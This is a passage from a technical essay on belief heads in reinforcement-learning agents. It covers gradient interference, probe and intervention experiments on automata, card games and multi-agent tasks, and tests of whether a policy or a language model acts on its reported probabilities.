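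If an agent is competent across a wide range of tasks, we can also learn about the policy's own estimate from its choices, without a head. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, rather than the true one, their procedure recovers that subjective model. This assumes that the agent has such a model and chooses consistently with it. Without that assumption, an agent could make every correct choice by looking it up in a stored table of histories, stakes and actions, and the probability recovered from its bets would summarize the table's entries.

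## What does training a belief head do to the policy?

Co-training a belief head changes the features that the policy head takes as input, so it can improve or harm the agent's play. In Hanabi, SAD's belief head improved play with some numbers of players and harmed it with others.

### Two gradients in one trunk

Write g_RL for the gradient of the reinforcement-learning loss with respect to the trunk's weights, and g_pred for the gradient of the prediction loss. One small training step of size η changes the reinforcement-learning loss by about

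−η · (‖g_RL‖² + λ · g_RL · g_pred)

The first term is the improvement the agent would have made without the head. The second depends on the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when the two losses push the trunk in similar directions and negative when they push it in opposite ones.

If a trunk has two weights and g_RL = (2, 0), the improvement without a belief head is 4η. With a belief head and λ = 1, the improvement rises to 6η if g_pred = (1, 3) and falls to 2η if g_pred = (−1, 3). In the second case, raising λ to 3 makes the policy's loss increase by 2η. Researchers call this gradient interference. If g_pred = (0, 3), the improvement stays at 4η, because the prediction loss changes only a weight that doesn't currently affect the policy's loss. A trunk can learn accurate belief features this way while the policy head ignores them.

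Even perpendicular gradients can slow the policy's learning, because many training programs cap the length of the combined gradient. Nasir and colleagues, for example, cap it at 0.5. If g_RL has length 0.3 and a perpendicular g_pred has length 1.2, the combined gradient has length of about 1.24. Scaling it down to 0.5 shrinks g_RL to 0.12.

The balance also shifts during training. When an agent rarely earns reward, g_RL is close to zero or mostly noise, so the prediction loss largely determines what the trunk learns. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related loss, which trains a value network to predict its own later features. This loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that it preserves useful information when the reward is uninformative but interferes with learning when the reward alone is enough.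 The policy may also not need a full belief. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent policy has to keep only the part that affects its best action.

### Why better play is weak evidence

Suppose the card player's trunk doesn't yet record hints. Hints predict the hidden card, so the prediction loss trains the trunk to record them. The policy head can then learn to play any hinted card, which raises the score. The agent would have learned this more slowly without the belief head, which gives a hinted card a 0.75 probability of being playable. But the policy uses only whether a card was hinted, so it would still play hinted cards if they were playable 60% of the time.

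A second loss can also help for reasons mostly unrelated to the hidden state. In networks trained on rare rewards, many units sometimes end up carrying the same information, and a rich prediction target may prevent this. Adding a head often means adding layers or memory too, and a larger network may learn better. An experimenter can check for these effects by making the networks equal in size, or by training an identical head on random targets.

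### Measuring reward and state separately

Allchin designed a set of tasks in which an agent's play and its knowledge of the state can be measured independently. Each task contains a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states according to the symbols it receives. In each training episode, the machine receives between 4 and 32 symbols. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

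In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent wins if the final number is even. An agent that tracks this always wins when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the best possible success rate is 0.75. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible one, so random play, which wins half the time, has a normalised return of 0.67 on parity.

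As in the T-Maze, the history determines the state exactly, so these experiments can show whether an agent learns to compute a hidden fact, but not how a policy handles a probability such as 0.75.

Besides the return, Allchin took three measurements:

- **State probe.** A linear classifier predicts the true state from the policy's features. The probe gap is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state.
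- **Supervised capacity.** A network of the same design trains directly on the true state. The recurrent network reached perfect accuracy, even on sequences four times longer than those in training, so any later shortfall is a failure of learning.
- **Intervention.** An edit pushes the features towards those of a different state. Allchin then checks whether the agent's preferred action becomes the one that the automaton's rules predict, and compares the result with a random edit of the same size.

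The training algorithm mattered a lot. A2C is a simple method that makes actions more likely if they did better than expected. PPO reuses each batch of episodes several times, limits how far each update can change the policy, and estimates the benefit of each action more carefully. Allchin tried both algorithms with two ways of assigning credit. "Full" credit gives every step the final reward, and "discounted" credit gives earlier steps less. The table shows averages over five training runs. In the second task, the agent wins if the symbols spell a binary number divisible by 3, and random play has a normalised return of 0.48.

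| Algorithm and credit | Parity: return | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: return | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On the parity task, A2C agents played no better than chance and their features contained almost no information about the state. After five times as much training, A2C with full credit reached a return of 0.95 and a probe gap of 0.34 on the divisibility task, but made no progress on parity.

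Allchin suggests that the obstacle in parity is credit assignment. A single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about an earlier choice. A head that predicts the state avoids this difficulty because it has a correct target at every step. Rewarding each improvement in the best achievable outcome also provides feedback at every step. When Allchin added this reward instead, the probe gaps rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on divisibility by 3, compared with 0.28 and 0.36 for a head that predicted the true state.

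Parity is a permutation automaton, meaning that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Later symbols therefore never erase the effect of earlier ones, and the agent has to keep a running count. A machine whose state is just the last symbol is much easier to track. Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new, randomly generated automata. The agents failed the state probe on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. Failing meant that the probe recovered, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. With a nonlinear probe, the agents still failed on 103 of those 106 automata.

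Agents that failed the probe usually played badly too. Their median return was 0.48, and their return reached 0.85 on only two of the 106 automata. A good policy without a decodable state was therefore possible but rare. These proportions don't carry over to tasks in general, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata of a kind that random generation seldom produces.

### When a true-state head helps

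Allchin then varied the difficulty by asking for numbers divisible by k, which requires the agent to track more states as k grows. One set of PPO agents trained on reward alone, while another also had a co-trained head that predicted the true state. The last column is the probe gap of the reward-only agents divided by that of the agents with the head.

| k | Return, reward only | Change in return with head | Probe gap, reward only | Share of the head's probe gap |
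|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

At k = 2 and k = 3, training on reward alone produces most of the state knowledge that the head would add, and adding the head hardly changes the return. At k = 11, reward alone produces less than a third of the probe gap that the head does, and adding the head nearly doubles the return. The trend in between is uneven, and the returns at k = 5 and k = 7 are uncertain by about ±0.25.

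The effect also depends on what the head predicts. A head that predicted the current symbol, which needs no access to the true state, gave no benefit on parity or at k = 3 and sometimes lowered the reward.

In another experiment, with k = 5, the agent received an extra symbol at each step. The symbol identified the current state with probability β and was otherwise random. A head learned to predict this symbol before the agent saw it.

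| Condition | Return | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| No extra symbol, no head | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Extra symbol always random, with head | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Extra symbol informative 10% of the time, no head | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Extra symbol informative 10% of the time, with head | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The head that predicted random symbols had as many parameters as the useful one and the same kind of loss, but it didn't help. So extra parameters and a second loss were not enough on this task. With informative symbols, most of the improvement came from seeing them. If Allchin had not tested the symbols alone, the head would have seemed responsible for the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.93. The head's own contribution was clearer on sequences of 65 to 128 symbols, much longer than any in training, where it raised the return from 0.61 to 0.80.

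Changing the task had a similar effect on reward. When Allchin added an action that left the state unchanged, the return at k = 5 rose to 0.89, but the probe gap rose only to 0.27, a little over half the value for agents trained to predict the true state.

### Knowing the state and playing badly

Poor play can have different causes inside the network. In one task, where the agent wins if the sequence ends in 1000, the probe gap was high, at 0.62, but the agents' normalised return was only 0.41. Allchin calls this a planning gap. In a task based on the checksum rule for product barcodes, the return was also far below the optimum, but the probe gap was only 0.03, so the features contained almost no linearly readable information about the state, even though a supervised network could learn it. Across the nine tasks with clearly suboptimal play, the returns gave little indication of which problem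 an agent had.

In a small preliminary study, Allchin also tried the barcode-free version of this idea on language models. In two training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the return collapsed below that of random play, but a probe could still decode the state from the features well above chance.

A state can be decodable without influencing what the policy does, so Allchin tested for influence by editing the features. In a task where the sequence must end in 101, the state was easy to decode but the agents played poorly. Editing the features produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Three of the five runs did better than random edits, and two did not. So the same algorithm on the same task produced some policies that responded to this direction in the features and some that apparently didn't.

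The results were more consistent for seven policies trained with a true-state head. The edits produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, against 0% to 21% for random edits. This is better evidence than a higher score because it connects the decoded state to the action. Plausibly, once the prediction loss has made the state easy to read, the policy head can quickly learn to use it too. However, the reward-only policies came from a task that Allchin had picked for its poor control, so the true-state head may not account for the entire difference. The edits also tested the direction the probe found, which may not match the computation the true-state head uses to make its prediction.

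### A card game with outcome heads

Haile (2026) added two heads to MuZero and trained the resulting system, SkyNet, on Skyjo, which is closer to the card games in which researchers usually want belief heads. Each player has twelve cards, most of them face down, and tries to finish with the lowest total. One head predicts which player will win, and the other predicts each player's final rank. Neither predicts the hidden cards. Haile also added "ego conditioning", which specifies whose point of view the network should take, so that each recorded game can provide training examples from every player's perspective.

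Early in training, SkyNet lost most of its games against an ordinary MuZero agent with the same amount of training, but it later overtook that agent. Each comparison used 1,000 games.

| Training iterations | SkyNet's win rate |
|---|---|
| 125 | 36.0% |
| 250 | 42.2% |
| 500 | 66.8% |
| 750 | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% |

Haile attributes the slow start to interference in the trunk from the extra losses while data is scarce. The weight on the winner loss was raised gradually from 0.1 to 0.5 to limit this interference. The explanation fits the pattern, but Haile inferred it from win rates and did not compare the two gradients. The slow start could also have occurred because the added parameters took longer to train.

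The later advantage can't be attributed to the heads alone, because the ordinary agent also lacked ego conditioning. Haile did not train a version with only the heads or only the conditioning. In a partial test, SkyNet played against a copy of itself with the conditioning switched off and won 69.0% of games at iteration 500 and 81.1% at iteration 1,000. The network relied on the conditioning by then, but removing an input the network was trained with may hurt its play more than never providing it.

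Haile also used linear probes to look for hidden information in the features, measuring their accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. SkyNet's R² was 0.076 for the total value of a player's own face-down cards and 0.168 for the opponent's. Both were negative in the ordinary agent. Haile interprets the positive values as traces of hidden information that the heads encouraged the network to retain. But R² was also negative for both totals in SkyNet's features before ego conditioning, so the conditioning seems at least as likely an explanation.

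These totals are also a poor test of belief. Nobody in Skyjo knows what the face-down cards are, so an opponent's choices give no information about them, unlike a partner's hints in Hanabi, and the best estimate comes from counting. Cards in the deck average about 5 points, so a player with more face-down cards will usually have a higher hidden total. The probes recovered the number of face-down cards well, with an R² of 0.85 for SkyNet, and that number alone is enough for a weak prediction of the total.

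The winner head's training loss fell from 1.16 to below 0.02 nats, which corresponds to giving the eventual winner a probability of about 98%. That looks too confident, since the game has random draws and many of the predictions are made early in play. The network may have partly memorised the stored games, in which case its probabilities would be poor estimates of the true chance of winning.

### Predicting teammates and opponents

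Haile did not train the same agent without its heads as a comparison. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* includes this ablation for a team system whose two heads predict teammates' motion and future reward. It uses two games where agents have a limited view. In one, five predators search a 12-by-12 map with obstacles for stationary prey, and fewer steps are better. In the other, three footballers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper.

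| Heads | Football success rate | Steps to finish predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and reward | 83.64% | 22.21 |
| Motion only | 72.97% | 24.52 |
| Reward only | 19.14% | 36.86 |
| Neither | 8.35% | 39.37 |

Without heads, the predators usually ran out of time, since they had at most 40 steps. With heads, they learned more slowly at first, as in SkyNet, and then overtook the other systems compared. Predicting motion helped far more than predicting reward. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests this is because the value head already learns to predict reward.

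The accuracy of the heads would have suggested the opposite ranking, with reward prediction above motion prediction. Across the two games, performance had an average correlation of 0.55 with the accuracy of reward predictions and 0.41 with the accuracy of motion predictions. So one head's accuracy can correlate more strongly with performance than another's, even when training that head improves performance less.

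In a team, each agent can broadcast features from the trunk that the prediction losses train, so better features improve its messages to teammates as well as its own decisions. When the predators had not yet found the prey, one agent's head predicted that the prey was in an unexplored part of the map, and the paper interprets this prediction as motivating exploration. The policy doesn't receive the prediction, so the prediction itself can't have motivated the agent to explore. At most, the agent explored because of information in the features that the head also used.

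*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separating the predictions would reduce interference in competitive games. Its system, MIX, has four recurrent encoders, which learn to predict opponents' next actions, opponents' observations, the future state, and the agent's own future reward, respectively. The policy learns how much weight to give each encoder's features, but the policy's loss doesn't update the encoders. The researchers compared MIX with a plain PPO agent, the same agent with four prediction heads, and an agent with a single recurrent encoder trained on all four predictions. The single encoder had as many parameters as MIX's four combined.

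In a predator-prey game where the agent could see only nearby predators, both the prediction heads and the single encoder improved on plain PPO, but neither did when all the predators were visible. The agent with prediction heads had no memory, so it couldn't combine evidence from earlier observations. Its improvement must have come from better use of what it could see at that moment, so the result doesn't show that the heads helped the policy form beliefs about hidden predators.

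MIX did best in both versions and in two other games where the agent could see everything. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues believe one reason is that it avoids gradient interference. Another may be that MIX could adjust the weight on each prediction, while the single encoder could not. In a food-collecting game, a version with four separate encoders but no adjustable weights did worse than MIX, so separate encoders can't fully explain MIX's advantage.

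The most useful prediction also varied by game. When the policy received features from just one encoder, the encoder that predicted future reward worked well in the predator-prey and food-collecting games but poorly in a small version of poker. In the poker game, the encoder that predicted the opponent's observations, which include the hidden card, did better than the full system.

### Describing the state in words

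Nasir and colleagues used a head that describes the agent's situation in words to test which of the many facts it covers help the policy. They trained agents on 60 grid tasks that give a reward only at the end. Agents with the head did better than plain PPO on all 15 medium-difficulty tasks and about 40% of the hard ones. In the medium tasks, the agent must create the target object before it can reach or hold it, and every earlier step requires only walking or picking something up. Both kinds of agent solved the easiest tasks and failed on the hardest.

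On a medium task where plain PPO failed, a head that described only position and progress did well, but one that described only the goal and current subgoal left the average return at around 0.1. This is some evidence against the idea that the head helps by informing the agent of its goal, which the agent isn't otherwise told. A likely reason for the difference is that the goal is the same in every episode of a task, so the head can learn a constant answer in its own weights without changing the trunk. Position changes at nearly every step, so the trunk has to track it for the head to predict it.

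On another medium task, though, agents with the complete description had a lower average return than those with two of the partial descriptions.

Nasir and colleagues also measured how easily a probe could learn facts from the trunk's features. With the full description, but not with plain PPO, it became progressively easier to tell whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent had reached. The features also varied in more independent directions, which fits the idea that the head acts as a regulariser. But they note that this variety also increases when an agent learns to complete its task, so it may be partly a result of success. They didn't edit the features, so their experiments don't show how much of this information the policy uses.

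## How can one test whether the policy acts on the reported belief?

A policy's features may contain accurate information about the hidden state that doesn't affect its choices. Herrmann and Levinstein address this with their fourth requirement for a belief, use, under which a system should tend to use the candidate representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output. A system can meet this requirement, like the other three, to different degrees.

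A test must show that changing the estimate changes the action in the way a belief should. If raising an agent's estimate that its card is playable made it discard the card, the estimate would affect the action, but not as a belief should. Herrmann and Levinstein find the right effect hard to specify for language models, because it depends on the system's aims. Accurate information helps both a truth-teller and a deceiver, but they say different things. The right effect is easier to specify for grammar. If an experimenter changes a model's internal representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should switch from "are" to "is". A card-playing policy is closer to the grammar case because its payoffs are known. Lowering its estimate that a card is playable from 0.75 to 0.5 should turn a play into a pass, or at least make playing less likely if the policy has learned the payoffs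 imperfectly.

Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss Harding's condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Mistakes are useful for testing a belief head because, while its reports are accurate, an agent that acts on them looks the same as one that has its own good estimate. Suppose the head gives each card in a group a 0.9 probability of being playable, but only half of them are. If the policy plays all of them, it may share the head's mistake. If it mostly plays the playable ones, it has information that the report lacks.

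### Best responses to stated beliefs

When the payoffs are known, the simplest test is to work out the best action under the reported belief and count how often the agent takes it. The economists Nyarko and Schotter ran this test on people in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (2002). Their subjects played a two-action game for money. Before each round, the subjects stated how likely the opponent was to choose each action, and were paid for the statement under a proper scoring rule. They chose the best response to their stated belief about three quarters of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random.

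Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found less agreement in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008). Their subjects played 14 different games with three actions each and failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of them, compared with the two thirds expected from random choice. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker concluded that people seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating a belief than when choosing an action. If so, people too can have something like a separate estimator, which gives considered answers to questions about beliefs but is only loosely connected to how they play.

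A low rate of best responses has other possible explanations, because the count treats small and large mistakes alike. In the running example, playing at a reported 0.65 loses 0.05 on average and playing at a reported 0.1 loses 1.7, but each is one failure. Someone whose stated numbers are slightly imprecise will often fail if many decisions are near the threshold.

A high rate of best responses is even harder to interpret. An agent that plays any hinted card best-responds every time to a head that reports 0.75 after a hint and 0.125 otherwise, but the agent may never compute a probability.

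Asking people for their beliefs can also change how they play afterwards, as Yamin and colleagues note in reviewing this literature. Reading a trained belief head's output does not change how the agent plays.

### Two conditions that need no payoffs

Yamin and colleagues wanted a test for language models, whose preferences nobody wrote down. They therefore assume only that the agent is close to rational for some preferences. Its choice probabilities q maximise

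Σₐ qₐ · U(a) − C(q)

U(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's belief, and C is a convex penalty on the choice probabilities. One choice of C gives the softmax rule, and another gives an agent that balances utility against staying close to a default policy. The utility of an action can depend on the hidden state but not directly on the observation.

If such an agent's reports match its beliefs, they meet two conditions:

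- Given the report, the action carries no further information about the hidden state.
- As the reported probability of a state rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are worth relatively more in that state.

With a single card and two actions, the second condition requires the chance of playing the card to move in only one direction as the reported probability that it is playable rises. A falling chance also meets the condition, because it would fit an agent that prefers to play unplayable cards. An experimenter who knows the payoffs can rule out that preference and require the chance to rise. With more than two actions, the test searches for relative payoffs that would make the observed shifts consistent.

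Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the data meet both conditions, some near-rational agent who truly holds the reported beliefs would produce the same data. A stricter test therefore needs further assumptions about preferences or access to the agent's internals.

The researchers applied the conditions to four diagnostic tasks. Two used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models built by a paediatric expert to represent feverish and crying children. The language models were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, all from 2025. For each of 200 cases per task, the researchers asked the model for the probability of the medical condition in one conversation and for a decision in another, and repeated this five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

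A statistical test rejected the first condition for all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure the violation's size, Yamin and colleagues trained one predictor of the true diagnosis on the reported probability alone and another on the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, including all four that involved heart disease. Recalibrating the reported probabilities didn't remove the violations.

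The second condition held up better. Decisions shifted strictly in the right direction in 9 combinations and were consistent with at least a weak shift in 6 more. The only clear violation was by Llama on the fever task.

These results suggest that the models' decisions draw on information that their stated probabilities leave out. But part of the gap may arise because the models stated their probabilities and made their decisions in separate conversations. If a model's stated probability varies between conversations, a decision from another conversation gives a second noisy measurement of the same estimate, which would improve the prediction even if both answers came from one belief. A belief head doesn't have this problem, because the head and the policy can use the same features at the same moment.

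A model may also act consistently with its reported beliefs without those beliefs being coherent. Yamin and colleagues checked whether each model's probability for a diagnosis equalled the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning one more fact about the patient. The models' probabilities usually deviated from this average by much more than a statistical baseline's did, and the models that passed the decision tests weren't reliably more coherent.

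### Why an accurate report passes

Yamin and colleagues describe passing the test as closer to not having disproved the report than to having proved that the agent holds the belief. This limitation is severe for belief heads, because training pushes the report towards the exact posterior, which meets the first condition whatever the policy does.

To see why, write η for the history, and let h = 1 if the card is playable. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a | η). It can't see the card, so once the history is fixed, the action says nothing more about h. Let the report r be the exact posterior, b(η) = P(h = 1 | η). Then

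P(h = 1 | a, r) = average of P(h = 1 | η, a) = average of b(η) = r

Both averages are taken over the histories that fit the observed action and report. The second equality holds because the action gives no information beyond the history, and the third because those histories all have the same posterior, r. The argument holds for any policy π, including one that acts at random or one that was never connected to the network that produced the report.

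The first condition can therefore detect information that the policy uses and the report lacks, but not the reverse. Suppose that, in the example with four histories, a broken head always reports the base rate of 0.5625. The agent's plays succeed 82.5% of the time, while only 30% of the cards it passes on are playable. Adding the action to the report reduces the squared error by 28%, so the head fails the condition. The separate network, which reports 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, meets it, although the one-bit policy can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.95.

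The one-bit policy also meets the second condition, because its chance of playing goes 0, 0, 1, 1 as the report rises. It would fail if, for example, it played at 0.5, passed at 0.7 and played again at 0.95. An agent that plays with the same probability whatever the report also meets the condition, because its choices don't shift at all.

An experimenter can learn more from behaviour by choosing which histories the agent sees. In the earlier mixture of selective and indiscriminate partners, the probability that a hinted card is playable rises from 0.625 to 0.673 after two hinted cards have proved playable, which takes it past the threshold of 2/3. A policy that acts on the posterior would therefore play a hinted card only after those two successes, while a policy that plays any hinted card would also play it before them. The comparison can rule out the habit of playing every hinted card,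 but a policy could still produce the expected behaviour by counting successful hints, without representing a probability.

### Editing the features

An experimenter can test directly whether the policy uses the estimate by changing it inside the network while keeping the history fixed. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes such interventions as changing a candidate representation, then checking whether the output changes in the predicted direction. If the belief head shares a trunk with the policy, the experimenter has to edit the shared features, because overwriting the head's output can't affect the action.

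Suppose the head is linear, so its log-odds are w · f + c for features f, weights w and a constant c. The smallest edit that changes the log-odds by Δ is

f′ = f + (Δ / ‖w‖²) · w

Lowering the report from 0.75 to 0.5 requires Δ = −1.10. If w = (1, 2), then ‖w‖² = 5, and the edit subtracts 0.22 from the first feature and 0.44 from the second.

Next, the program runs the policy head on the edited features. If the policy's preference for playing over passing is v · f plus a constant, the edit changes it by Δ · (v · w) / ‖w‖². With v = (1, 1), the preference falls by 0.66, so a play becomes a pass if the preference was less than 0.66. With v = (2, −1), v · w is zero and the action stays the same. In that network, the policy does not depend on the feature direction that the belief head uses at this layer.

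But an unchanged action doesn't prove that the policy ignores the underlying estimate. The trunk may hold two copies of the estimate, one used by the belief head and the other by the policy head, and an edit along w would change only the belief head's copy. Editing an earlier layer, before the trunk makes the copies, would change both. Moving the features along the difference between their averages in high-report and low-report games would also change both, but it would change everything else that varies with the report too, such as the trunk's record of whether there was a hint.

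When the belief is an input to the policy, the experimenter can swap one value for another. The main worry then is leakage, where the policy uses small differences in the value as a code for something else.

### Reasons an action might change

An edit can change the action for reasons unrelated to belief. A large enough edit in any direction may disrupt the policy, and a disrupted policy with two actions will take the predicted one about half the time. Researchers therefore also make random edits of the same size and compare how often each kind of edit produces the predicted action.

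Even a well-aimed edit can create features that no real game would produce. The policy was never trained on such features, so its action may not show how it normally behaves. Copying the relevant part of the features from another game keeps that part realistic, although its combination with the rest may still be impossible. Varying the size of the edit also helps, because if the policy acts on a probability, small changes near its threshold should affect its action more than equal changes far from it.

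Experimenters can also check the edit with the belief head, which should now output the intended probability for the target card and roughly its original probabilities for the others. If the predictions for all five cards in a Hanabi hand move together, the edit has changed more than the belief about one card. When an experimenter deletes a direction instead of shifting it, a new probe trained on the remaining features should fail to recover the belief. If the probe succeeds, the policy could still use the same information from those features, so normal play after the deletion would be little evidence that the policy ignores the belief.

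Entangled features cause the most trouble. A good policy plays a card when it is likely to be playable, so features that track that probability also track the decision to play. A probe for "playable" may therefore find the direction that stores the decision, and shifting activations along that direction will change the action even if the network contains no belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's main example of an intervention has this weakness. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark had a language model answer "True" or "False" and shifted its activations along directions that seemed to encode whether a statement is true. Directions that encoded the answer "True" instead would have had much the same effect.

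One remedy is to train the policy on two versions of the card game, with a visible flag to identify the version. The second version swaps the payoffs for playable and unplayable cards. Raising the probability that the card is playable should then make the agent play in the first version and pass in the second. By contrast, a direction that stores the decision to play would push the agent towards playing in both.

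### Interventions on networks trained to predict

The cleanest successful interventions come from networks trained to predict sequences, without reward. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two simple automata that respond to each other. Predicting this output as well as possible requires a posterior over each automaton's hidden state. Linear probes recovered both posteriors from the final layer with an R² of at least 0.992.

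Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one automaton with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. They compared the network's next prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the replaced belief. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and this target. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its output from the belief's value. But the method failed to steer the network's predictions for some of the processes they tried.

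Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar representations in six existing language models. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 random processes with hidden states. As the model processed the sequence, its features came to encode the posterior over those states, and the best probes had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Two kinds of edit to that part of the features left the predictions about as accurate as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

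In a family of processes called Mess3, the posterior and the next-letter probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe can't show whether a model represents the hidden state or just its own next output. Balcells and colleagues therefore designed three more families in which the posterior contains more information than the next-letter probabilities. In those, the probes recovered more about the posterior than the next-letter probabilities alone could explain. A test in a card game needs to separate belief from action in a similar way.

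Training pushes a language model to use the posterior, but it may not push a policy to do the same. The prediction loss penalises any error in the next-letter probabilities, which depend directly on the posterior, whereas an error lowers a policy's reward only if it leads to a worse action.

### Interventions on policies trained by reward

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most convincing editing experiments on an agent trained on reward. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Bush and colleagues trained a small linear probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both did far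 better than probes given the raw board, so the agent's layers had already done much of the computation needed for these predictions.

The researchers then built 200 levels with a short route and a long one for the agent, and 200 more with two routes for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. At each step, they added the probe's "never" direction to the features for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for entering it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of about the same size.

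| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because random edits often succeeded in about 30% of levels. The standard deviation across random directions was as high as 38 percentage points, so a single random direction could appear effective by chance. The probe directions did better at every layer, with little variation between probes.

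This is good evidence that a reward-trained policy can use information that a simple probe finds. But that information is about the agent's own future moves. The agent sees the entire Sokoban board, so there is no hidden state for it to form a belief about. The edits changed a plan, which is much closer to the decision than a belief is.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing a belief about something hidden. In its game of tag, a team of robots defends a location against attackers who approach from the left, approach from the right or move at random, and the defenders aren't told which strategy the attackers are using. The defenders' policy first predicts a set of labelled concepts, including the attackers' strategy and whether an opponent is within tagging range, and then uses these predictions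 to choose its actions. In the "hard" version, the later layers receive only the predicted concepts, while the "soft" version adds a side channel for other information.

Overwriting the concepts in the hard version changed behaviour as expected. When the experimenters forced the strategy prediction to "left" or "right" in simulation, the defenders moved to that side to intercept. When they forced the prediction that an opponent was in range, the defenders tried to tag much more often. These edits show that the policy depends on the concept values, but they don't fully separate belief from decision. Defenders should nearly always go where the attackers go, so the policy could treat "left" as an instruction to move left.

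Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest checking whether replacing false beliefs with true ones improves performance, as it generally should. Zabounidis and colleagues made a corresponding test by supplying the correct concept values. On physical robots, where the trained policies made many more errors, correcting every concept raised the hard version's win rate from 25% to 95% but lowered the soft version's from 10% to zero.

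The soft version may have failed because its most important errors were in quantities that the experimenters couldn't correct, rather than because the policy was ignoring its concepts and relying on the side channel. It had only three concepts to correct, and they didn't include the opponents' position and orientation. In the hard version, correcting the same three concepts gave a win rate of just 20%, while correcting position and orientation alone gave 80%.

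The prediction of the hidden strategy had some effect of its own. The hard version got it wrong 53% of the time on the physical robots, and the win rate was 60% rather than 95% when this prediction alone was left uncorrected. Each rate comes from only 20 episodes, so the sizes of the smaller differences are uncertain. Zabounidis and colleagues also found that correcting range and target made the strategy predictions less accurate, which is a reason to check the other predictions after any edit.

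A policy for Indian rummy would be a good subject for a test on hidden cards. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a linear probe that predicts the opponent's hand from the 256 features of such a policy's trunk. The baseline was a card counter that assigns equal probability to every card whose location is unknown. The 13 cards that the probe rated most likely included more of the opponent's actual hand than the card counter's 13 did, by 9.9 percentage points. The trunk must therefore contain information learned from the opponent's draws and discards.

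Editing the features could test whether that information affects the policy's own discards, which the probe can't show. In rummy, players collect runs of the same suit and can pick up an opponent's discard. If the policy uses that information, shifting the features towards "the opponent holds the 7 and 8 of hearts" should make it less likely to discard the 9 of hearts. The same edit should have little effect on how likely it is to discard a card that wouldn't help that hand, and random edits of equal size shouldn't produce this pattern.

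## What changes when the agent is rewarded for its report?

The belief heads and probes described so far learn from a supervised loss. A designer can instead make the report one of the agent's actions. On each turn the policy chooses both a move and a probability, and the probability's score becomes part of the reward. Language-model agents often work this way, because one network writes both their stated beliefs and their actions. Such an agent has incentives like those of a person paid for good forecasts, and some of these incentives can change how it plays.

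### The same score as a loss and as a reward

Suppose the score is a Brier penalty with weight w. A supervised head's training takes the games the agent played as given. If the report is an action, the agent instead maximises

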